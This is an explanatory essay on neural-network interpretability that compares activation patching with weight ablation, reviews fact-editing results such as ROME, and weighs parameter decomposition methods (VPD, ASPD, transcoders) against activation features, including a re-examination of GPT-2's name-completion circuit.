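Changing the activation shows that the neuron's state mattered on this input, but not why the neuron was in that state or how it would respond to another input. Removing the weight shows how the neuron's responses depend on a property that stays the same across inputs, but we couldn't tell from the first row alone that the weight had also been keeping the neuron inactive on other inputs.

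Patching also requires choosing a replacement value, such as zero, an average or the value from another prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues consider avoiding this choice an advantage of their method. But their method requires choosing how to split the weights, and removing an axis piece of the identity matrix has different effects from removing a diagonal piece.

The two kinds of experiment are closer than they seem. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, use an equation that shows why. If an engineer adds a rank-one piece, which reads along a and writes along b, to a weight matrix W, then on the input x:

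(W + b aᵀ) x = W x + (a · x) b

The left side changes the weights, and the right side changes the activations by adding the vector b in an amount that depends on the input. For example, removing the piece of the identity matrix that reads (1, 1) subtracts (3, 3) from the output when the input is (3, 3) and nothing when the input is (3, −3). On a single run, a researcher could therefore get exactly the same output by changing the activations instead of the weights.

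The important difference is that a change to the weights specifies what will happen on every possible input, whereas a patch specifies only one case. How long the change lasts isn't essential, since a change to the weights can also be brief. While training a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues choose the masks separately for each text and each position in it, so a piece can be missing at one word and present at the next. Patching can show that a "Texas" state led to "Austin" in one run, while ablating a piece can show whether the same lasting part of the network contributes to many answers, provided that researchers check many inputs.

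Some of Bushnaq and colleagues' ablations also illustrate the problem of background conditions. After "< u , v", their model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece of an MLP layer lowers this to 0.158, removing a piece of another layer lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then gives more probability to other marks, such as ")". It still predicts that something needs closing, so the two pieces seem to help it choose the right bracket.

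Removing one output piece in the last attention layer essentially destroyed the prediction of ">", whereas removing the other output pieces that the researchers had identified in that layer lowered its probability only to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think the piece probably matters because it sets the typical size of the activations, not because it does anything sophisticated. Judged by removal alone, it would be the most important part of the layer, but it may just keep the layer working rather than help choose the bracket. Researchers could test this by checking whether what the piece does changes when the prompt calls for a different bracket.

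### Where facts seem to be and where edits work

If a network stores a fact in a particular place, we might expect changing the weights there to be the best way to change the fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on many facts and found that the average effects were largest in fairly early MLP layers, so they developed a method called ROME to edit the weights there. It adds a rank-one matrix to one layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as the wrong city for a landmark. ROME worked very well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the facts were stored.

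Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and measured both the tracing effect and the success of edits at a range of layers. Their measure of success was

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 achieves 0.7 of a possible 0.8, so it scores 0.875.

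Causal tracing located many facts outside the layers that Meng and colleagues edited, but editing those layers still changed the facts. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

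Part of the explanation may be that there was little left to predict, since ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. These high scores also make the result important. If edits work at almost every layer, a successful edit can't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made, because the edit might have worked even at a layer that never stored the fact.

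Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. It starts from a noisy prompt and changes the weights to make the correct answer more likely. Tracing did predict success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better. Tracing seems to show where useful information is present during a run, and editing where a new weight could override it. Neither is quite the same as finding the weights that normally produce the answer.

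Later work made the evidence from editing look even weaker. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They added a simple vector to the outputs of the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. This made the model more truthful, and doing the same at 16 random heads was much less effective. A comparison with random heads is the kind of control that should support a claim about location.

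But the simple vectors were far from the best possible edits. When Wang and Veitch used training to search for the best edit at each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to what training could achieve without restricting the edit to a set of heads. They then tried 24 single heads picked at random, and five were just as effective, although none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch conclude that changing a behaviour by editing one place provides little or no evidence that the place encodes the behaviour.

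Location does sometimes matter. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that finds neurons related to a fact and then edits them. When the researchers edited random neurons instead, keeping the rest of the procedure the same, the edits succeeded less often and carried over less well to related questions. This is evidence that the selected neurons have some connection with the fact, but an edit that puts in a new answer is closer to the stimulation experiment than to a lesion.

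Deletion is a more direct test, because it doesn't give the network anything new. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (November 2026) tried to delete facts using parameter decomposition. They applied VPD to the same 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, and added a training objective that rewarded pieces whose removal would suppress one fact and little else. None of their six settings worked on the 34 facts, even though they had trained on those facts. Weak edits left the facts in place, and strong edits damaged neighbouring facts or the model's general performance. The method sometimes chose identical pieces for different facts.

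They had slightly more success using targeted parameter decomposition on facts about film directors in a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. Removing the resulting pieces lowered accuracy on these facts from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before accuracy on other film facts fell. The damage was more specific than when they removed random pieces, clearly in one decomposition and slightly in another. An editing method that doesn't identify particular pieces lowered accuracy by about 0.70, though the researchers hadn't checked its side effects at that strength.

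These results are disappointing for an engineer who wants to delete a fact. The comparison with random pieces tells us more about parts than the comparison with the stronger method does, because a method can disrupt a mechanism reliably without singling out any of its parts. The targeted pieces' advantage over random ones is modest evidence that they have something to do with the facts. The damage to neighbouring facts suggests that the pieces aren't dedicated to one fact each. They could still be parts, because one part can belong to several mechanisms, but the damage counts against the idea that each fact has a separate component.

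Editing guided by activation features had a similar problem. Proud and Fram tested a method called PISCES, which uses these features to decide how to change the weights. Models edited with PISCES were hard to retrain on the deleted material, but so were several models edited the same way using random features. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the effect came from choosing the right features.

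Because a change to the weights affects every run, researchers also have to check for unintended changes. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) lists the usual requirements for an edit: it should produce the new answer, carry over to other ways of asking and not apply where it shouldn't. Even edits that meet these requirements individually can, in large numbers, undo earlier edits, disrupt other knowledge or weaken safety-related behaviour. If a piece had only one function, editing it should have few side effects, so measuring them is also a way to test what the piece does.

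### Rewriting one piece by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues made an edit of this kind without further training. They wanted their small language model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Most colons aren't part of emoticons, so the edit couldn't simply put "o" after every colon. They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon, and chose one of them.

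The edit kept this piece's read direction and replaced its write direction with one based on the vector that the model uses to score the token "o". The piece's reading is negative at the start of an emoticon, so the researchers reversed the vector to make the edit raise the score for "o". They could set the strength of the edit with a single number. The probability of "o" after the start of an emoticon rose as they intended.

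For comparison, the researchers trained LoRAs (small low-rank additions to a weight matrix) on the same matrix. Each training example was the start of an emoticon with the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded the LoRA for making the model predict "o" and penalised it for changing other predictions. They then compared side effects at similar levels of success.

| LoRA trained on | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on other text |
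|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Not smaller than the hand edit's |
| 947 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

With enough examples, ordinary training produced a better edit than editing by hand did. Bushnaq and colleagues still see some promise in hand editing when examples are scarce or when someone needs to understand the edit. They call the case "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. They also describe the investigation as very preliminary and expect that there are better ways to edit the piece.

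The LoRA's better score doesn't make it a better candidate for a part. It was trained to produce a new behaviour, and Wang and Veitch's experiments show that training can often do this in places that had no special role before. The hand edit is more informative because the researchers based it on their interpretation of the piece and had no opportunity to search through thousands of possible edits for one that happened to work.

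But the edit shows only that the read direction picks out the beginnings of emoticons, which is half of that interpretation. The researchers discarded the original write direction, so the result would have been much the same even if no later layer had used what the piece originally wrote. The piece's causal importance at the start of emoticons suggests that it did contribute something there. Removing it and checking the model's emoticons would test this directly. Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap between "np" and "pd" is better evidence about whole pieces, because it used the original write directions in new contexts.

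## Whether the two decompositions describe one mechanism or two

Experiments on weights also involve activations, and vice versa. To stimulate a parameter component (a piece of the weights), a researcher has to add activation along its read direction. To explain why a "Texas" feature leads to "Austin", a researcher has to know which weights respond to that feature. This suggests that activation features and parameter components belong to a single mechanism. But they could also be competing descriptions of it, in which case at least one is wrong.

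The definition of a mechanism suggests that two accounts describe the same mechanism if they explain the same phenomenon and include matching parts with matching activities, organised in the same way.

Two decompositions describe the same mechanism only if they explain the same phenomenon. An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, while VPD's pieces are supposed to account for everything a model does with ordinary text. This difference in scope doesn't mean they describe two mechanisms, since an account of one heartbeat and an account of heartbeats in general describe the same heart. But a graph for the Dallas question and a set of pieces for indenting CSS describe different mechanisms, even if both are correct.

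If the phenomenon is the same, there are four possible answers, depending on how the parts are related.

| Answer | What would have to be true | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism described twice | Each part on one list corresponds to a part on the other | The same heart valves under their English and Latin names |
| One mechanism with both kinds of part | The lists contain different parts that work together | Neurotransmitters and receptors |
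| Two levels | The parts on one list make up the parts on the other | Ion channels and nerve cells |
| Rivals | The lists imply different results for the same experiment | A chemical and an electrical theory of how one particular synapse works |

### One multiplication, two readings

The best argument for a single mechanism is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a matrix consists of two rank-one pieces. Piece A reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 0), and piece B reads (1, −1) and writes (0, 1). On the input (3, 1), A's reading is 4 and B's is 2. They contribute (8, 0) and (0, 2), so the output is (8, 2). In general,

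W x = (v₁ · x) u₁ + (v₂ · x) u₂ + …

where each v is a read direction and each u is a write direction. We can take the right side as an account of the weights, in which pieces respond to the input and add something to the output. We can equally take it as an account of the activations, in which the output contains 4 units of one feature and 2 units of another. The 4 and the 2 are the same numbers in both accounts, so anyone who splits a matrix into rank-one pieces gets a set of output features for free.

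The two accounts leave out different things, however. We can't work out from the coefficients 4 and 2, even with the write directions, what the matrix would do with the input (1, 3). We can work that out from the pieces (the readings would be 4 and −2), but not which input the network received. Similarly, a biologist who catalogued only receptors and one who catalogued only neurotransmitters would list no items in common, but they would be studying one mechanism, because receptors bind neurotransmitters. The arithmetic therefore supports the view that activations and weights are both parts of one mechanism better than the view that the two accounts describe the same mechanism twice.

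The comparison isn't perfect, because a neurotransmitter molecule is an entity and a coefficient is only a state. But a mechanism with parts made of weights and states made of activations is still one mechanism.

A more serious limit is that the equation holds for every way of splitting the matrix, including bad ones. Each set of weight pieces therefore comes with some set of features, but these may not be the features a sparse autoencoder would find, and the pieces behind a sparse autoencoder's features may not be the ones VPD would find. Experiments are needed to test whether they match.

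### Learning the features and the pieces together

*Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) describes activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), a method that ties the two decompositions together during training.

It starts by defining causally how pieces and features are related. A piece's write effect on a later feature is how much removing the piece changes the feature's coefficient. An earlier feature's read effect on a piece is how much removing the feature changes the use of the piece. Ideally, each piece would affect, and be affected by, only a few features. But with 24,576 pieces and as many features, training for this would require testing about 604 million pairs at every step.

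ASPD avoids this by pairing each piece with one feature from the start. An encoder reads the residual stream r and gives each feature a coefficient s, setting all but the largest to zero. The same coefficient operates a gate on the piece with the same number:

g_c = 1 if s_c is above 0, and 0 otherwise

ŷ = g₁ (v₁ · x) u₁ + g₂ (v₂ · x) u₂ + … + g_C (v_C · x) u_C

Here x is the input to the weight matrix and ŷ is an approximation of its output, y = W x. Suppose a piece has a reading of 4. If its feature has a coefficient of 0.7 or 1.4, the gate is open and the piece contributes 4u. If the coefficient is 0, the piece contributes nothing. So the feature determines when the piece contributes, and the piece's read direction determines how much.

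Training reduces two reconstruction losses:

internal loss = mean of ‖y − ŷ‖²

activation loss = mean of ‖r − r̂‖²

where r̂ is what a decoder rebuilds from the coefficients s. The activation loss makes the coefficients work as a dictionary for the stream, as in a sparse autoencoder. The internal loss makes the gated pieces reproduce what the matrix does. VPD, by contrast, judges its pieces largely by the model's final output, so in a deep model the training signal has to pass back through many layers before it reaches the matrix.

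### Transcoders as weight decompositions

A transcoder is a special case of this scheme, obtained by dropping the activation loss, giving the encoder the matrix's own input x, and using the same direction v for the gate and for the reading. A piece then contributes (v · x) u when v · x is positive and nothing otherwise, which equals ReLU(v · x) u. This is the formula for one unit of a transcoder, apart from the constants, which the derivation leaves out. *Weights Read and Write Features* concludes that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method.

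If this is right, the line between the two families of methods is much less sharp than it seemed. But the argument depends on a loose definition of weight decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues require the pieces to sum to the network's parameters, which neither a transcoder nor ASPD has to satisfy.

A matrix with a single weight of 1 shows why this matters. It returns every number unchanged, and a transcoder can reproduce it with two units. Unit A activates when the input is positive and outputs it unchanged. Unit B reverses the input's sign, activates if the result is positive, and reverses the sign again in its output.

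| Input | Unit A adds | Unit B adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Every output is correct. Treated as pieces of weight, however, A is 1 × 1 = 1 and B is (−1) × (−1) = 1, so their sum is 2, twice the network's actual weight.

The decomposition implies that removing B should affect only negative inputs. But subtracting B from the real weight leaves 1 − 1 = 0, and the network then returns 0 for every input. The transcoder therefore reproduces the matrix's outputs perfectly but gives the wrong result for removing a piece. ASPD's two losses don't rule out the same mistake, so an ASPD piece is a good candidate for a part of the network only if removing it from the real weights has roughly the effect that the decomposition implies.

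### Scores against VPD

The researchers compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder for a single matrix. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models: an MLP matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an MLP matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. In each case they measured interpretability, overlap between pieces, matching of meaning, and success at editing.

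For the interpretability score, a language model was given five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

To measure how well the pieces and features matched in meaning, the researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and found the feature that each piece affected most. The judge then rated how similar the piece's texts were to the feature's, from 1 (different) to 3 (similar). The score is the average rating minus the average for random pairs.

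In the editing test, the researchers chose a target feature from that separate autoencoder and identified the pieces with the strongest estimated effect on it. They subtracted those pieces from the real weights and calculated how much of the total change in all features was in the target feature. The table gives this share as a multiple of the share for randomly chosen pieces.

| Measure | Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
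|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (chance is 0.2) | GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| | Gemma | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| | Qwen | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Matching of meaning (chance is 0) | GPT-2 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| | Gemma | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| | Qwen | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Editing (a random edit scores 1) | GPT-2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| | Gemma | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| | Qwen | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

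When the researchers edited several features at once, ASPD's advantage over random edits rose to 11.1 times on Qwen, compared with 0.8 for VPD. VPD's pieces also overlapped far more on the larger models. On Gemma, a pair of VPD's pieces shared an average of 44% of the tokens on which either was active, compared with 3% for ASPD.

ASPD clearly beats VPD here, but its lead over the transcoder is much smaller. ASPD and the transcoder are about equal on matching, and each does better on some of the other comparisons. On Qwen, the target received 5.3% of the total change with ASPD and 5.0% with the transcoder, so most of the difference between 6.7 and 2.5 comes from how badly each method's random edits did. Shares of about 5% are large for one feature out of tens of thousands, but the other 95% of the change fell on untargeted features.

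The tests somewhat favored ASPD over VPD. Two of them score pieces by their relation to a sparse autoencoder's features, a relation that ASPD's training encourages and VPD's doesn't. VPD's interpretability on GPT-2 also rose from 0.37 to 0.53, about the same as the transcoder's, when the researchers ignored cases where a piece's causal importance was below 0.1. Ignoring these cases hardly helped on the larger models.

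Poor matching between VPD's pieces and activation features could be evidence that the two decompositions describe different mechanisms. The results for Gemma and Qwen are weak evidence of this, because the judge could hardly tell one VPD piece from another in those models. VPD seems to have failed on their matrices, so we can't infer from these results whether a good decomposition would match the features. GPT-2 is a better test, because VPD's pieces were fairly interpretable there. They matched features better than chance, though much less well than ASPD's did.

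Even a perfect set of pieces might not get a perfect matching score. A piece that responds to "Dallas" and writes "Texas" would be active on fewer texts than the "Texas" feature it affects, so a judge might well call the two different. This difference would be a sign that the piece does something useful, because a matrix that wrote only what it read would not recall any fact.

### The name-completion circuit

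The researchers also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, which gave 442,368 pieces. They used these to re-examine the model's best-known circuit, which performs indirect object identification (IOI). For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In 2022, another group worked out which attention heads matter for this task and what each head attends to, but not which weights in the heads are responsible.

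To find out how pieces in different matrices are connected, the researchers calculated an interaction score. For a piece 1 that writes to a later piece 2, it is

interaction = average of [g₂ × g₁ × (v₁ · x)] × (u₁ · v₂)

The part in square brackets measures whether the two pieces are in use at the same tokens, and u₁ · v₂ measures how well piece 1's write direction aligns with piece 2's read direction. Suppose u₁ · v₂ is 6, the pieces are in use together at 1% of tokens, and piece 1's reading there is 2. The average in brackets is then 0.02, and the score is 0.12. If the pieces were never in use together, the score would be 0, even though u₁ · v₂ would still be 6.

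The table lists the main steps they recovered. A head attends from one position to another when a query at the first matches a key at the second, so the query and key matrices each have their own pieces.

| Type of head | What it attends to | Pieces that ASPD found |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | From "went" to "John" | One active on names, which contributes to one that marks "follows a name" |
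| Duplicate token | From the second "John" to the first | One active on "John", which contributes to one that marks repeated names |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | A query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow names |
| S-inhibition (discourages repeating the subject) | From "to" to the second "John" | A query piece for prepositions and a key piece for names, stronger on repeated ones |
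| Name mover | From "to" to "Mary" | One for "female", which promotes women's names and suppresses men's |

The steps also connect across heads. The piece that marks repeated names and a piece from the induction head are among the strongest contributors to the S-inhibition head's name pieces. The S-inhibition head's output then contributes to the name mover's queries. Deleting the induction head's query and key pieces from the real weights eliminated the attention from "John" to "went". Deleting the corresponding pair in the S-inhibition head greatly reduced its attention to the second "John".

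This is good evidence that features and weight pieces can fit into one organisation. The pieces are in the heads that earlier researchers had identified, in the expected order, even though the method wasn't trained on the known circuit. The interaction score also needs both weight alignment and co-activation, because alignment alone would include connections that are never used, and co-activation alone would include unconnected pieces.

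The circuit is incomplete in important ways, though. The researchers found pieces for women and women's names but none for "Mary", so the pieces can explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it prefers "Mary" to "Anna". They found many similar pieces for tokens that follow a name, but only a few were important, and they suggest that feature splitting may be the reason. The deletions changed where the heads attended, but this doesn't show that they changed the answer. The interaction scores also leave out a step that rescales the stream between layers.

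### A match made in training

The main objection to using ASPD as evidence for a single mechanism is that it assigns each piece and its feature the same index before training starts. One coefficient then controls both, so they are active on the same tokens. In the model-wide decomposition, the query, key and value matrices of a layer also share a single gate, so pieces with the same index in all three are active on the same tokens. The match between pieces and features therefore follows from how ASPD is set up.

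ASPD's pieces matched features from the separate autoencoder, whose dictionary had no role in training them, so the match isn't only an effect of the shared gate. But both dictionaries were trained with the same recipe, including the same rule for choosing active features and the same average of 32 active features per token. The agreement may partly reflect what that recipe tends to find.

The gate is also a poor guide to the order of events. For attention output matrices, the encoder reads the stream after the attention layer has written to it, so the result of the multiplication determines which pieces are counted as having taken part in it. A researcher can reasonably label pieces this way afterwards, but nothing in the network can work that way. The network has no gates and applies the whole matrix every time.

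If ASPD's pieces also met VPD's requirements, the case for counting them as parts would be much stronger. The researchers tested two of these requirements on the transcoder. Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights lowered its interpretability on all three models, for example from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen. Matching improved on GPT-2 but got much worse on Qwen, where the score for editing a single feature barely changed. Requiring unneeded pieces to be harmless when switched on at random lowered interpretability more, to near chance on every model (0.18, 0.24 and 0.22).

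The demands may be correct but hard to train for, or the pieces people find easiest to label may not be independent pieces of the weights. The researchers don't claim to know which. They still believe the demand for harmless pieces is important, because it makes pieces "modular" and should prevent feature splitting, but they doubt whether anyone can obtain such pieces in practice. Until someone does, the evidence better supports treating ASPD's pieces as descriptions of what a matrix does on ordinary text than as separable parts of its weights.

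### Why the lists don't match item by item

ASPD pairs every piece with one feature, but in one of the researchers' own examples, the read direction of a query piece in GPT-2 Small lines up with three features of the stream. The piece is active on texts about technology, car and airplane companies. A piece can respond to several features when its read direction overlaps with each of them. For example, if two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), with coefficients of 2 and 3, a piece that reads (1, 1) responds to both and has a reading of 2 + 3 = 5. Another piece could read (1, 0), so one feature can also contribute to several pieces.

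Some features may have no corresponding piece in a particular matrix. When the researchers let the encoder read a matrix's own input instead of the residual stream, most of the resulting pieces were active on very few tokens, and those tokens had little in common. The researchers hypothesize that each module processes only a small amount of the information in the stream and discards the rest. They train on the stream anyway, and assume that a piece paired with a feature the matrix doesn't use will end up with very small weights.

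If the hypothesis is right, a matrix's pieces cannot correspond one-to-one with the stream's features. One matrix may use a feature that another doesn't, and a feature that nothing reads does not belong on any list of parts.

This rules out at least the simple form of "one mechanism described twice", but not one mechanism with both kinds of part. Acetylcholine, a common neurotransmitter, binds to several kinds of receptor, and some receptors respond to more than one chemical, but biologists don't conclude that transmitters and receptors belong to different mechanisms.

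### Doubling an activation without changing the output

Rescaling the original neuron, which has read weights (1, 2) and write weight 3, gives another way to compare the two kinds of description. Suppose an engineer doubles the read weights to (2, 4) and halves the write weight to 1.5. On the input (1, 1), the total is now 2 + 4 = 6, so the activation is 6 instead of 3, and the output is 6 × 1.5 = 9, as before. On (1, −1), the total is −2, and the output is still 0. The two versions give the same output on every input, because doubling the total doubles the ReLU's output and halving the write weight cancels that.

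| Description | Original neuron | Rescaled neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Read weights | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Write weight | 3 | 1.5 |
| Activation on (1, 1) | 3 | 6 |
| Read direction, ignoring its length | Along (1, 2) | Along (1, 2) |
| Active on (1, 1)? | Yes | Yes |
| Active on (1, −1)? | No | No |
| Contribution to the output on (1, 1) | 9 | 9 |
| Output on (1, 1) without the neuron | 0 | 0 |

The last five descriptions remain true after the change. They include facts about weights, such as the direction the neuron reads, and facts about activations, such as the inputs on which it is active. The sizes of the weights and the activation change, but their combined contribution is still 9.

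Experimental results can also depend on the scaling. Halving the activation on (1, 1) lowers the output to 4.5 in both neurons, but setting the activation to 2 gives an output of 6 in the original and 3 in the rescaled one. The finding that "an activation of 2 produces 6" is therefore true only of the original network, while the effect of halving the activation or removing the neuron is the same in both.

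The gated neurons in current language models allow a similar change. Doubling the read direction that sets the sign and halving the write direction leaves the output the same, but doubling the gate's read direction instead would change the output.

By the four conditions, the two neurons have the same mechanism for turning inputs into outputs. The result would be different if the phenomenon were learning, because the size of an activation would then be relevant. In ordinary training, the adjustment to a write weight is proportional to the neuron's activation, so a single step on the input (1, 1) would change the rescaled neuron's write weight by twice as much as the other neuron's.

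Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Marr's levels to assign activations to a network's algorithm and weights to its implementation. Rescaling also weakens this division. If the algorithm is what the two neurons have in common, it includes neither the activation of 3 nor the read weight of 2.

### Levels and rivals

Williams and colleagues describe another kind of level. Mechanisms can be nested: an activity treated as simple at one level, such as a nerve cell's firing, has its own mechanism at the level below, such as ion channels opening and closing. They point out that no single level is the mechanistic one, and that lower levels need not be more real or more important.

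Networks do have levels of this kind. In the name-completion circuit, for example, the induction head attends from "John" to "went" because of the query and key pieces inside it. VPD's subcomponents can similarly make up a larger component. But features and weight pieces are not nested in one another. A "Texas" feature comes after the weight pieces that write it and before the ones that read it, rather than being made of either.

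The remaining possibility is that the two decompositions are rivals. Cammarata contrasts studying a network's own neurons and circuits with training a second model to approximate the network and studying that instead. He thinks the second approach to interpretability usually ends up ignoring the original network. This disagreement is real, but it doesn't separate methods that decompose weights from methods that decompose activations. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are second models, and so are ASPD's encoder, decoder and gates. VPD falls in between, because its pieces have to add up to the network's own weights but a separate network predicts when they are needed.

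Activation features and weight pieces conflict only when they imply different results for the same experiment. The transcoder with two units for a single weight is one such case, because it implies the wrong result for removing unit B, whatever purpose the decomposition serves. Similarly, a decomposition that treats "blue square" as a single unit is wrong if removing a language model's response to blue leaves its response to squares intact.

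Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This leaves room for both kinds of decomposition, but not for one whose predictions fail.

### Different tools for different pieces

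Some researchers expect to need several methods for a practical reason, which is that a transformer contains several kinds of thing. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, compares interpretability methods to the different microscopes that biologists use on a cell. Balsam's guess is as follows:

| Where in the network | Balsam's expected tool | Reason |
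|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Something like a block-sparse featuriser | Its activations have a rich geometry |
| MLP layers | Fairly easy to interpret already | Their neurons are fairly sparse |
| Attention | Parameter decomposition | It has had the most success there, in Balsam's experience |

A block-sparse featuriser is a generalised sparse autoencoder that gives each feature several coefficients instead of one, so a single feature can cover a circle or a curved surface. In an image model, one rabbit feature has the ears in one region and the face in another.

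This division of labour fits the idea of one mechanism with both kinds of part. The stream does no processing, so there is little to describe there except activations. Attention has no neurons to start from, so its weights are the natural thing to split. But the results from the two tools have to fit together. If a block-sparse featuriser finds a circle of weekdays in the stream, someone still has to show that the attention pieces respond to a position on that circle. Otherwise researchers would have good accounts of neighbouring parts but not of how they are organised.

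Balsam also thinks parameter decomposition might "solve the whole thing", as some colleagues at Goodfire believe it will. Even then, Balsam would want a method for discovering the geometry of the pieces to understand how they are related.

### What counts as a circuit

These disputes stem partly from uncertainty about what researchers are looking for. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field needs "a clearer ontology of computation in neural networks", meaning a clearer account of what kinds of thing take part in it. The essay began with a Darwinian picture in which training selects among circuits, so some survive and others die out. CarolusRenniusVitellius came to think that this picture takes the hardest question for granted. Its predictions depend heavily on how one defines a circuit and its environment, and the obvious definitions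 don't seem consistent.

The essay's partial solution is to look for things in a network that training selects as a group, on the idea that the parts of a circuit appear and disappear together. This could give researchers evidence about whether the two decompositions describe one mechanism that they can't get by comparing the finished decompositions. If a weight piece and the feature it writes always appeared at the same stage of training, and disappeared together when further training removed an ability, researchers would have a reason, independent of any shared gate or recipe, to assign them to one mechanism.

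Such a test would need care. A feature can't carry information about Texas before some weights write it, so the two would often appear together for that reason alone. Cases where one is present without the other would be more informative. A feature might survive after training has removed every piece of the weights that read it, or a piece might continue to respond to a feature that nothing writes any longer.
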